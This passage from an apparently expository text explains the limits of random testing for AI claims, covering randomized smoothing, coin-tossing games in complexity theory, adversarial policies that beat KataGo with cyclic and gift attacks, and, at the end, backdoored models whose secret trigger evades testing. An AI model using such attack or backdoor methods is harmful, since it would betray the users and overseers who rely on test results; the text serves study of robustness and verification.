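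The formula need not hold for the original image, because all the errors could in principle lie farther out than the typical noise. Ford and colleagues report that training made one MNIST network more robust to small changes but no better in noise. But for the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier. If a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. When μ is one in a million, a typical noisy copy passes the test and has an error within 4.75σ.

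### Replacing the classifier by a vote

Randomized smoothing gets around this by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the image x, runs the old classifier f on each, and returns the most common label. A small region of errors near x has little effect on the vote, because few noisy copies land in it. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for such votes, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one for normally distributed noise.

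Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x as A with probability p > 1/2. If an attacker shifts the image by u, the noisy copies shift by u too. The proof establishes how low the probability of A can then fall, over all classifiers that start with probability p.

To lose as many votes as possible, f should make its errors at the points that become most common after the shift, relative to how common they were before. The ratio of the two probability densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of u, and it increases with that distance. The worst f therefore answers A on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u, and something else on the far side. To give A the share p at the start, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the image closer to it by |u|, the length of u, so that the share of A falls to

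Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |u|/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as |u| is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the share of the runner-up label. When p_B = 1 − p, it simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.999999, R is 4.75σ, exactly the distance at which f has its nearest error when the boundary is flat. At that error rate, an attack on f itself can succeed at 4.75σ or closer, but no attack closer than 4.75σ can change the result of the vote. The proof holds for any architecture of f and any training method.

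Sampling is now enough, because the approver only has to estimate p. As in Freivalds' check, the checker makes the random draws, so the guarantee holds even if an enemy picks the image and the change. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 agree, the zero-failure bound allows an error rate of about 7 in 100,000, so the certified radius is at most 3.8σ. Certifying 4.75σ would take about 6.9 million copies with no errors.

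### The price of the certificate

A larger σ gives a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture. The network has to train on noisy images, since it would otherwise never have seen anything like the copies it votes on. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown:

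| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These figures date from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the best results available now. They come from 500 test images, which gives the 49% a margin of error of about four percentage points. Each certificate covers every small change to one image, but the claim about images in general still rests on that sample.

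Certifying one image took 110 seconds. A user who only wants a label can run the vote on 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close to call, the procedure abstains, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving the image towards the point where two labels tie, even while staying within the certified radius.

The radius describes a small ball, measured in Euclidean length. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each number by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Brightening the whole picture by a single step has length 1.52, so a certificate with radius 1.0 doesn't cover it. Most classifiers would surely tolerate that much brightening, but p alone isn't enough to prove it. Cohen and colleagues prove that any change longer than R could overturn the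 vote of some classifier with the same p.

Newer methods certify the original network instead of a vote. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use random changes to estimate the range of values at each neuron, then pass those ranges to a formal verifier such as auto_LiRPA. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, they report certified distances up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomized smoothing, with 99% confidence or more.

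The longer distances have a weaker basis. The sampled ranges are narrower than those of a fully formal method, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that a fraction of the changes may fall outside them. They use extreme value statistics to limit how far outside, and argue that the ranges very probably hold for every change. That argument extrapolates from the most extreme values in the sample to values outside it, so it assumes that the network behaves regularly there. The proof for smoothing doesn't need this assumption, because it allows for the worst possible f.

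## Playing against a random opponent

The robustness claim for image classifiers had two quantifiers, both "for every", so an approver could draw an image and a change together and treat the pair as one random input. That doesn't work when "for every" and "there is" alternate. Random draws can replace a "for every" if the approver accepts the usual small failure rate, but someone still has to search for an object that satisfies the "there is".

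### One search for each draw

Suppose an AI planning system recommends that a hospital ward employ 30 nurses. A week has 21 shifts. A demand pattern x gives the number of nurses needed in each shift, and a schedule y lists who works when. The recommendation relies on a claim of quantifier depth two:

*For every demand pattern x there is a schedule y that covers x and respects the nurses' contracts.*

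The approver draws 2,995 demand patterns from a distribution D and runs a scheduling program on each. If the program finds a valid schedule every time, the zero-failure bound applies as before, and with 95% confidence at most one pattern in a thousand lacks a schedule. The approver doesn't have to trust the program, because anyone can check the schedules it finds. A poor program can miss schedules that exist, which may lead the approver to reject a good recommendation but not to approve a bad one.

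The price is one search per draw. If a search takes an hour, 2,995 of them take about 125 days on one machine.

If the search fails, the approver may also never learn whether no schedule exists or the program just didn't find one. Sometimes a short argument shows that none exists. For example, if each nurse works five shifts, 30 nurses can fill 150 places, so no schedule covers a pattern that calls for 160. Without such an argument, the approver may have to rule out every candidate, as with the van routes. A schedule is a table with 30 × 21 = 630 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2^630 candidates.

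### Drawing the schedules at random

The approver could skip the search and draw schedules at random too, but this works only if good schedules are common. If a share g of all schedules is good, k random draws miss them all with probability (1 − g)^k, so finding one with 95% probability takes about 3/g draws. Suppose the contracts require exactly five shifts a week. A nurse's row of 21 random entries has exactly five shifts with probability 20,349/2^21, or just under 1%. All 30 rows do with probability 4 × 10^(−61), and a good schedule must also meet the demand. The approver can do better by drawing only from schedules with five shifts per nurse, but good ones may still be rare among those.

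Some claims have many witnesses. Babai and Moran (1988) give the example of testing whether a 300-digit number N is prime. A factor other than 1 and N would be a witness that N is composite, but random guessing won't find one if N is the product of two 150-digit primes. The Solovay–Strassen test looks for a different kind of witness, a number that fails an equation that would hold if N were prime. If N is composite, a random candidate is such a witness with a probability above 50%. The probability that a thousand random candidates all miss is then below 2^(−1000), so if none of them is a witness, it is safe to call N prime.

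Both kinds of witness prove the same fact, but random sampling easily finds only one of them. As with Freivalds' check, the approver needs to know in advance that the share of witnesses is either zero or large, and nobody has a similar result for nurse schedules.

### Games against nature

The ward's manager has to respond to each day's patients before seeing who arrives the next day. The claim that the ward can cope is then a claim that the manager has a winning strategy in a game. It has depth 14: for every set of arrivals on Monday there is a response such that for every set of arrivals on Tuesday there is a response, and so on until Sunday.

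*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) studies such games when the opponent plays at random. Coin tosses replace each "for every", and the question is whether the player can win with probability at least 1/2. In the ward example, the opponent is the stream of admissions, which is not chosen to overwhelm the manager.

The standard form of the problem is stochastic satisfiability. It starts from a logical formula whose variables are each 0 or 1. The player sets some of them and coins set the others, in a fixed order, and the player wins if the formula comes out true. The rules for the value of the game, as Lee and Jiang (2019), in *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, give them, work backwards from the end:

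- Once every variable has a value, the game is worth 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.
- Where the player sets a variable, the value is the larger of the two possible values.
- Where a coin sets a variable, the value is their average, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

A true "for every" would take the smaller of the two.

Take a game with four variables. The player sets a, a fair coin sets b, the player sets c, and another fair coin sets d. The player wins if all three of these conditions hold:

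- a or b is 1.
- a is 0, or c is 1, or d is 1.
- a, b and c are not all 1.

If the player sets a = 0, the last two conditions hold, and the first depends on b. If a = 1, the first condition holds and the player has to satisfy the other two. When b = 0, setting c = 1 always wins. When b = 1, setting c = 1 breaks the third condition, so the player sets c = 0 and needs d = 1 to win.

| a | b | Best c | Chance of winning |
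|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | either | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | either | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Averaging over b gives 1/2 for a = 0 and 3/4 for a = 1, so the player sets a = 1 and the game is worth 3/4. Against an opponent who chooses b and d, the same game is worth 0, because the opponent answers a = 0 with b = 0, and a = 1 with b = 1 followed by d = 0 if necessary.

The order of moves also matters. If the player had to set c before seeing b, the game would be worth only 1/2. Phan and Vardi (2022), in *DPER*, point out that taking a maximum and taking a sum don't generally commute, so software that solves these formulas has to respect the order. For the ward, the claim that a single schedule works in most weeks is much stronger than the claim that most weeks have a schedule that works.

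### Why coins don't make the game easier

Papadimitriou proved that the problem is as hard in the worst case with a random opponent as with one who plans ahead. Both versions are complete for PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

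A polynomial amount of memory is enough, because a computer can work through the tree of possible games one branch at a time, storing only the current moves and a partial result for each level. The running time can still double with every extra variable.

The random version is at least as hard as the adversarial one. Let v be the value of the game against coins. If the player can beat every opponent, v is 1. If not, every strategy loses to at least one sequence of moves, and the coins produce that sequence with positive probability, so v is below 1. If the player must also get heads on an extra fair coin to win, the new game has value v/2, which is at least 1/2 only if v = 1. Answering Papadimitriou's question for the new game therefore decides the adversarial one. In the example, v is 3/4 and the new game has value 3/8, so the answer is correctly no.

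This argument depends on distinguishing a winning probability of exactly 1 from one that may be extremely close to 1. If a strategy loses to only one sequence of 640 coin flips, it wins with probability 1 − 2^(−640). As with the sorting function that has one bad input, an approver who tolerates a small failure rate wouldn't care about the difference. The problem might be easier with a gap, meaning a promise that the player either wins nearly always or loses nearly always.

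Even a very crude estimate of the player's chance of winning is as hard to compute as solving the adversarial game. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, states a theorem that follows from Shamir's result about interactive proofs and the work of Lund and others that led to it. For any constant c below 1, a fast procedure turns every problem in PSPACE into a stochastic formula with n variables whose value is exactly 1 if the answer is yes and below 2^(−n^c) if the answer is no. With 10,000 variables and c = 1/2, the player either wins for certain or has a chance below 2^(−100), so a crude estimate would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

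More sampling can't fix this, because the difficulty is in finding the player's best moves, or in showing that none are good enough. If the best moves were known, a few dozen random games would be enough to tell a value of 1 from 2^(−100).

The hardness extends to problems that people might want to solve. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1993) consider a traveller crossing a network whose links fail at random during the trip. Computing the traveller's best chance of getting across is PSPACE-hard, even if the answer may be wrong by an exponentially large factor. They prove a similar but weaker result for solitaire Mah-Jongg with arbitrarily many tiles and the hidden tiles in random order.

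These are worst-case results, and ordinary instances can behave differently. Littman (1999) ran a solver on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables each in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*. Formulas in which coins set every variable took the most work at their peak, although in theory they are no harder than formulas that alternate between coin tosses and a player's moves. At a player's move, the solver can often stop after finding one good option, but at a coin toss it usually has to work out both outcomes and average them.

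### A refuter that only tosses coins

Condon and colleagues studied debates between two players in front of a judge with limited computing time. Player 1 claims the answer to a yes-or-no problem is yes, and Player 0 claims it is no. They had already shown that such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE when both sides play as well as possible, even if the judge reads only a fixed number of bits of the transcript.

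The 1993 paper then replaces Player 0 with a source of coin tosses, so each of Player 0's moves is a random string. Condon and colleagues prove that these debates still decide all of PSPACE, and that the judge still reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. Player 1 has a strategy that makes the judge accept a true claim every time, but the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, whatever Player 1 does. The chance that the judge accepts a false claim in all of 13 separate debates is below one in a million.

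A refuter who understands nothing about the subject can therefore be as useful as a perfect one, provided the debate has the right form. Random admissions would seldom produce the one week that the ward can't handle. The theorem works because the players first use polynomials to translate the claim about the ward into another game, in which a false claim fails against most random challenges. Freivalds' check applies the same idea to a matrix.

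Player 1 then has to answer questions about all possible weeks at once, which can take an exponential amount of computation. The translation also needs a precise rule for who has won. Researchers who propose training AI models through debate mostly have in mind questions without such a rule, so they use a skilled opponent instead of coin flips.

### A gap and a fixed number of rounds

The debates that decide all of PSPACE need more rounds as the problem gets larger. With a gap and a fixed number of rounds, coin-tossing games are much weaker.

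Babai and Moran describe these games as a contest between King Arthur and the wizard Merlin. Arthur tosses coins that everyone can see. Merlin always finds the best move, but Arthur doesn't trust him. Merlin wants to convince Arthur that a claim is true. The rules must guarantee that Merlin's chance of winning is above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

One of their examples concerns two networks, each with 20 numbered points and some lines between them. The claim is that none of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 ways to renumber the first network makes it identical to the second. In a protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, Arthur secretly picks one of the networks, renumbers it at random and asks Merlin which one it was. If the claim is true, Merlin can always tell. If it is false, he can only guess and is right half the time, so his chance of answering correctly 20 times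 in a row is about one in a million. This protocol works only if Merlin can't see Arthur's random choices, but Babai and Moran give another in which those choices are public.

AM is the class of problems that such a game can settle with one random challenge from Arthur and one reply from Merlin. Babai proved that a game with any fixed number of rounds can be rewritten in this form. The main step swaps a move by Merlin with the coin tosses that follow it.

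Suppose Merlin sends a 20-bit message, then Arthur tosses coins to check it. Assume for simplicity that a true claim always has a message that passes, while for a false claim every message passes with probability at most 1/3. If Arthur has to go first, Merlin can choose a message to suit the coins. So Arthur sends 14 independent sets of coins and requires the message to pass with all of them. If the claim is false, any particular message passes all 14 checks with probability at most 3^(−14). There are 2^20 possible messages, so by the union bound the chance that any of them passes is at most 2^20/3^14, or about 22%. That is still below 1/3, so Merlin gains little from seeing the coins first.

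Each swap makes the messages longer. If each one makes them ten times as long, three swaps multiply the length by 1,000 and 50 swaps by 10^50. The University of Washington lecture notes *Arthur-Merlin Games* give this growth as the reason the argument fails when the number of rounds increases with the size of the problem. Babai and Moran can still halve the number of rounds in that case, but half of a growing number also grows, so halving doesn't reduce it to two.

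A practical advantage of a single challenge is that other people can reuse the proof. If everyone agrees on a random string from, say, a Geiger counter, Merlin can publish one reply and later generations can check it. Babai and Moran note that this fails if Arthur must toss coins after Merlin's move and then wait for another reply.

AM probably doesn't include every claim of depth one. Babai and Moran show that if every "for every" claim with a quickly checkable condition had a proof of this kind, claims of every fixed depth would be no harder than claims of depth two, which most complexity theorists doubt. A short coin-tossing game can therefore check a universal claim that has a gap, or can be given one as in the network example, but probably not every universal claim.

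### What the gap is worth

Without the gap, the question is whether the winning chance is at least some exact threshold. In the simplest case, which has coin flips but no player, the question is whether at least half of all inputs satisfy some condition. Problems of this kind form the class PP. If 640 coin flips choose the input, the share that satisfies the condition can differ from one half by as little as 2^(−640). Telling apart two shares that differ by η takes on the order of 1/η² draws, which here is about 2^1280, so sampling is infeasible. If the share is known to be either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, the majority among 79 draws is right at least 99% of the time.

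The table shows what remains after coins replace each "for every". Littman gives the classes for three of the cases without a gap.

| Original claim | With a gap | With an exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| For every x | Sampling alone (BPP) | Counting (PP) |
| For every x there is a y | One challenge, one reply (AM) | At least as hard as PP |
| There is a y such that for every x | One message, then a random check (MA, part of AM) | Guess y, then count (NP^PP) |
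| Any fixed depth | AM | No similar collapse known |
| Depth that grows with the problem | PSPACE | PSPACE |

BPP contains the problems that a fast program that flips coins can answer with a small chance of error. It is the only entry in the table for which sampling is enough. PP also has no player, but it depends on an exact count.

An approver can create a gap by allowing either answer in borderline cases, as the PROVERO tool did for adversarial density. The ward's approver might accept a plan that works in at least 99.9% of weeks, reject one that works in less than 99%, and allow either answer in between. A modest sample is then enough to estimate how often a plan works. But this replaces the original question with an easier one about typical weeks, whereas the gap in Freivalds' check is a mathematical fact about the original claim.

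### What looking ahead costs

For a game against chance, a planner can estimate the values by simulation. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) analyses a method that works even if there are infinitely many possible states. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Instead of these probabilities, the planner is given a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action.

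From the current state s, the planner tries each of k actions C times in the simulator. It does the same from every state it reaches, and continues for H steps. It then works backwards, starting from 0 at the end:

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × (average of V_{h−1} over the C sampled next states)].

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, h is the number of steps left, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula alternates between a maximum and an average, like the rules for stochastic satisfiability.

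The running time is on the order of (kC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner needs only a good estimate of the average value, and a small sample can provide that even though it gives little information about where an action might lead.

The running time is exponential in H, though. Suppose the ward's manager has 10 possible responses each day and simulates each one 20 times. Looking three days ahead takes about 200³, or 8 million, simulated days, which is eight seconds at a million simulated days per second. Looking seven days ahead takes 1.28 × 10¹⁶ simulated days, or about 400 years at the same speed.

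The sample sizes in the proof are far larger. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.5, and a plan that should come within 0.1 of the best possible value, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give H = 9 and C of about 27 million, for a total of more than 10^69 steps. That is too many to run, so a practical planner uses smaller samples and gives up the guarantee.

Kearns and colleagues show that exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. For example, suppose a combination lock opens for exactly one of the 10^7 possible sequences of seven responses and gives no clue until the end. A planner has to try millions of sequences. The lock involves no chance, so all the difficulty comes from the "there is".

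### Averages inside averages

Estimates inside other estimates also converge slowly. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2018) studies averages of quantities that depend on other averages. A related paper, *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018), gives poker as an example. A player deciding whether to bluff simulates an opponent's reaction, and the simulated opponent simulates her. Each layer of reasoning about the other player adds a level of sampling inside the previous one.

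Let D now be the number of levels of nesting, so D = 0 is an ordinary average, and let T be the total number of samples. The mean squared error shrinks as T^(−1/(D+1)) for functions that never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input, and as T^(−2/(D+2)) for smooth functions. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so its exponent is half as large.

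With D = 0, both formulas give the familiar 1/T. With D = 3, they give T^(−1/4) and T^(−2/5). If all the constants are 1, the samples go much less far:

| | D = 0 | D = 3 | D = 3, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error with a million samples | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.063 |
| Samples for a typical error of 0.01 | 10,000 | 10^16 | 10^10 |
| Extra samples to halve the error | 4 times | 256 times | 32 times |

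A maximum has a corner where two options are equally good, so only the slower rate is guaranteed in general. A yes-or-no question about an inner average is worse because the answer jumps at the threshold, so a small estimation error can reverse it when the true average is very close to the threshold. A gap between the true average and the threshold would prevent this.

The planner also has to spread its samples over all levels. For smooth functions, Rainforth recommends making the number of samples at each inner level proportional to the square root of the number at the outermost level. With D = 3 and a million samples, that means about 251 outer draws and 16 at each of the three inner levels. If the planner keeps the number of inner samples fixed and only adds outer draws, its estimate will eventually stop improving, because the inner errors don't average out.

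When the planner takes a maximum, those errors make its estimate too optimistic. Suppose the manager compares 10 responses that would each succeed half the time, using 20 simulations for each. The best-looking response will succeed in about 67% of its simulations on average, purely by luck. When the planner looks several days ahead, it carries these inflated values back into earlier decisions. An approver shouldn't accept the planner's own estimate of how well its plan will do.

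### Testing a fixed strategy

An approver can avoid most of these problems by asking for a strategy instead of a value. The AI system submits a program that reads the week so far and picks the next response, and the approver fixes that program before drawing any tests. Because the program makes the choices, nobody has to take a maximum. Only averages of averages remain, and Rainforth and colleagues show that these reduce to a single ordinary average when nothing nonlinear comes between them.

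The approver can therefore simulate whole weeks and count the failures. If the program copes with all 2,995 independent weeks, the approver can be 95% confident that it fails in at most one week in a thousand, as with the sorting function. This takes 20,965 simulated days instead of 1.28 × 10^16. The claim had depth 14, but the program supplied all seven "there is" choices and the random weeks replaced all seven "for every" choices.

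If the program fails in many weeks, the approver still doesn't know whether a better one exists, just as a failed search for a nurse schedule didn't prove that none existed. If it passes, the result applies only to opponents that play the way the simulator does.

Random play is an especially weak test in long games. Suppose a strategy has one flaw, which an opponent can exploit only by making ten particular moves in a row, each chosen from 20 legal moves. A random opponent does this with probability 20^(−10), about one in 10 trillion. The chance that it happens even once in 2,995 games is about 3 in 10 billion, but an opponent who knows the sequence wins every time.

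## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Researchers have trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each removes any group of the other's stones that they completely surround. KataGo plays far better than any human, but it loses nearly every game to one of these opponents, which beginners can beat.

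### Two claims about KataGo

An approver would normally judge a Go program by its results against other strong players. Let D be a distribution over a pool of such players. Each test draws an opponent from D and plays one game. If KataGo wins 2,995 games in a row, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence in this claim:

*Against an opponent drawn from D, KataGo loses with probability at most 0.001.*

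A user may want something stronger:

*For every opponent, KataGo wins more than half of its games.*

The first claim can be almost certain while the second is false. Suppose D picks evenly from a million players, one of whom has a method that always beats KataGo, while the others never win. KataGo's loss rate under D is one in a million, and it wins all 2,995 games with probability 99.7%. If the player with the method isn't in the pool, no number of games drawn from D will reveal the method.

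Real matches usually cover few opponents. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. If those games were independent random samples, the 95% upper limit on its loss rate would be 14%, but they involved only four opponents.

Taken literally, the second claim is almost certainly false for any program, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. An opponent that simply plays better than KataGo would also reveal little about a specific flaw. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore looked for opponents that are cheap to train and weak against everyone else. The claim they put to the test is roughly this one, though the threshold of one half is mine:

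*For every opponent that takes less than half as much computation to train as KataGo did, KataGo wins more than half of its games.*

### Training against a frozen program

KataGo chooses a move in two steps. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and then a tree search examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and better than any human with 128 or more visits.

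The researchers froze KataGo so that it could not learn from the games. They could run its network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Their own program started as a much smaller network with random weights, played KataGo repeatedly, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program first played early, weak versions of KataGo, because a random network would lose almost every game to the full-strength version, and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

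A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first opponent trained this way won by getting KataGo to pass in positions that KataGo would lose under the scoring rules. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. The same opponent lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched to forbid early passes.

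Repeating the training against the patched program produced an opponent that uses a different method, the cyclic attack. The opponent places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the opponent surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

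Training this opponent took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 14% of a deliberately low estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate of the share is 10%. KataGo had played about 57 million training games against itself, but an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it.

### Confirming that the opponent wins

The new opponent is a witness against the claim about every cheap opponent. Unlike a list that breaks the sorting function, it takes many games to check, because both programs choose their moves partly at random. "This opponent usually wins" is itself a statistical claim. Wang and colleagues report these results against the unpatched KataGo:

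| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last row represents 36 wins in 50 games. An opponent that wins half its games on average would do at least that well about once in 770 such matches, so it is safe to say that this one usually wins. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 58% to 84%.

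Like the sorting function, the opponent has to be fixed before the games that are counted. Wang and colleagues compared its saved versions over 50 games each and report a result from about a thousand games for the strongest, so luck could have had only a small effect on the result.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to prevent these losses. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Given a billion visits in five positions where it had lost with a million, KataGo still chose a losing move every time.

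### Beginners beat it, and experts can copy it

A Go novice among the researchers beat the cyclic opponent as both Black and White, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On KGS, a public Go server, the opponent played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human beginners beat the opponent. Ordinary ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number for strength.

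Some simple opponents did not find the flaw by accident. One played random legal moves, like the coin-tossing opponents in complexity theory. None did well once KataGo searched at least four positions per move.

Humans can learn the cyclic attack from game records. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat anyone. Other people have since repeated the attack against several other Go programs. The trained opponent was less effective against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though this is still more than the best humans could expect.

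### Defences and new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Even without search, the May 2023 version beat the known opponent in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits of search.

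Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

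A reader of the blog post *even superhuman go ais have surprising failure modes* had suspected that convolutions caused the flaw, and that patches only moved it around, "like squeezing a balloon". The transformer experiment counts against the first suspicion, because cyclic attacks still worked:

| Defended program | New opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Opponent's training computation, relative to the program's |
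|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The figures in the last column include the training of the earlier opponents on which each new one was built. The transformer's figure is high because that program was trained only briefly, so its opponent doesn't count as needing little training under the restricted claim. The program was still strong, reaching ninth place on KGS and winning two of three games against professionals.

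The December 2023 version of KataGo also lost to a new method, the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The opponent uses the free move to revive a group that was effectively dead. Pelrine repeated this attack against KataGo without search, but it takes more precision when KataGo searches more.

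The defences did make attacks harder. Two further opponents, trained separately against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether longer training would have raised the win rate at 4,096 visits, since an opponent can make little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then improve abruptly.

For the same reason, an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety. In rounds five, six and eight, the newly trained opponent did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more. An approver who stopped there might have concluded that the defence worked. But the opponent from round nine, which trained for longer than most, beat the KataGo versions from all three of those rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had got stuck on mediocre attacks.

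Amateurs can defend against the cyclic attacks by capturing the small inner group before they lose the ring around it. Once they know this, variations of the attack make little difference to them, whereas KataGo's network had to learn nearly every variation separately.

Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's network, which combines convolutions with a transformer and was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable. A similar pattern has since appeared outside Go, in neural networks that correct errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extra training cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

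### Adding found opponents to the test pool

An approver who learns of an opponent that beats KataGo will naturally add it to the pool. As with a mix of kernel tests, this gives only a limited guarantee against each opponent. If ten such opponents each get 5% of the draws and KataGo loses at most 0.1% of all games, it loses at most 2% of its games against any of the ten. The guarantee doesn't cover opponents outside the pool.

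In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new opponents to KataGo's training. By May, one opponent's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. Testing against a pool containing both would have made the May version look nearly fixed. Yet a third opponent won 75% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits after 293 GPU-days of further training, or 0.7% of the computation used for KataGo.

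The approver could instead sample from the process that finds opponents, by repeating the training with fresh random choices. If 59 runs all failed to produce a winning opponent, the approver could be 95% confident that the chance of success in any such run is at most 5%. At 293 GPU-days each, the runs would take about 17,000 GPU-days, or 42% of what KataGo's own training took. The result would cover only that training procedure, and an attacker can use a different one or train for longer.

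Tseng and colleagues still see some hope in this approach. KataGo can learn to beat any fixed opponent with little computation, so training against a large enough collection might eventually teach it to beat the others too. The main obstacle is finding the opponents, which took 18 times as much computation over the nine rounds as training KataGo to defend against them.

### Ordinary players

Matches against ordinary strong players are good evidence of how well a Go program will serve for practice and game review, as long as its users resemble the pool of opponents. People who use it for these purposes have nothing to gain from a trick that beats only computers. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before their work.

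The reply fails where people gain from beating the program, as in a tournament with prize money or a ranked match on a public server. Only one of them needs to search for a weakness, because the others can copy the attack. Once players on the server have read about the cyclic attack, the approver's sample no longer represents how they play, even if they are the same people. Keeping the program's code private gives limited protection, because people have used the attack, first found against KataGo, to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

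## A model that misbehaves on one secret input

Nobody planted KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack, and finding an opponent that could exploit it took years of computing time. A company that trains a model for someone else can skip this search by choosing in advance which input the model will get wrong. Security researchers call this kind of hidden flaw a backdoor and the input that activates it a trigger.

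Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on 2,995 applications that the company has never seen, and every decision is right. The bank can then be 95% confident, by the zero-failure bound, that the model is wrong on at most one application in a thousand. The model can be this accurate and still have a backdoor that makes it approve any application containing a secret trigger. Ordinary applicants never send the trigger, but an applicant who has bought it from the company gets a loan every time.

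Random testing is a poor way to find one bad input among N. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can differ from an honest one on inputs that no efficient tester can find by queries, so choosing the test inputs cleverly doesn't help either. Such a model passes the bank's tests with practically the same probability as an honest one, so a clean result is no evidence against a backdoor. If the bank thought there was a 5% chance that the company had planted one, it should still think so after a million clean tests.

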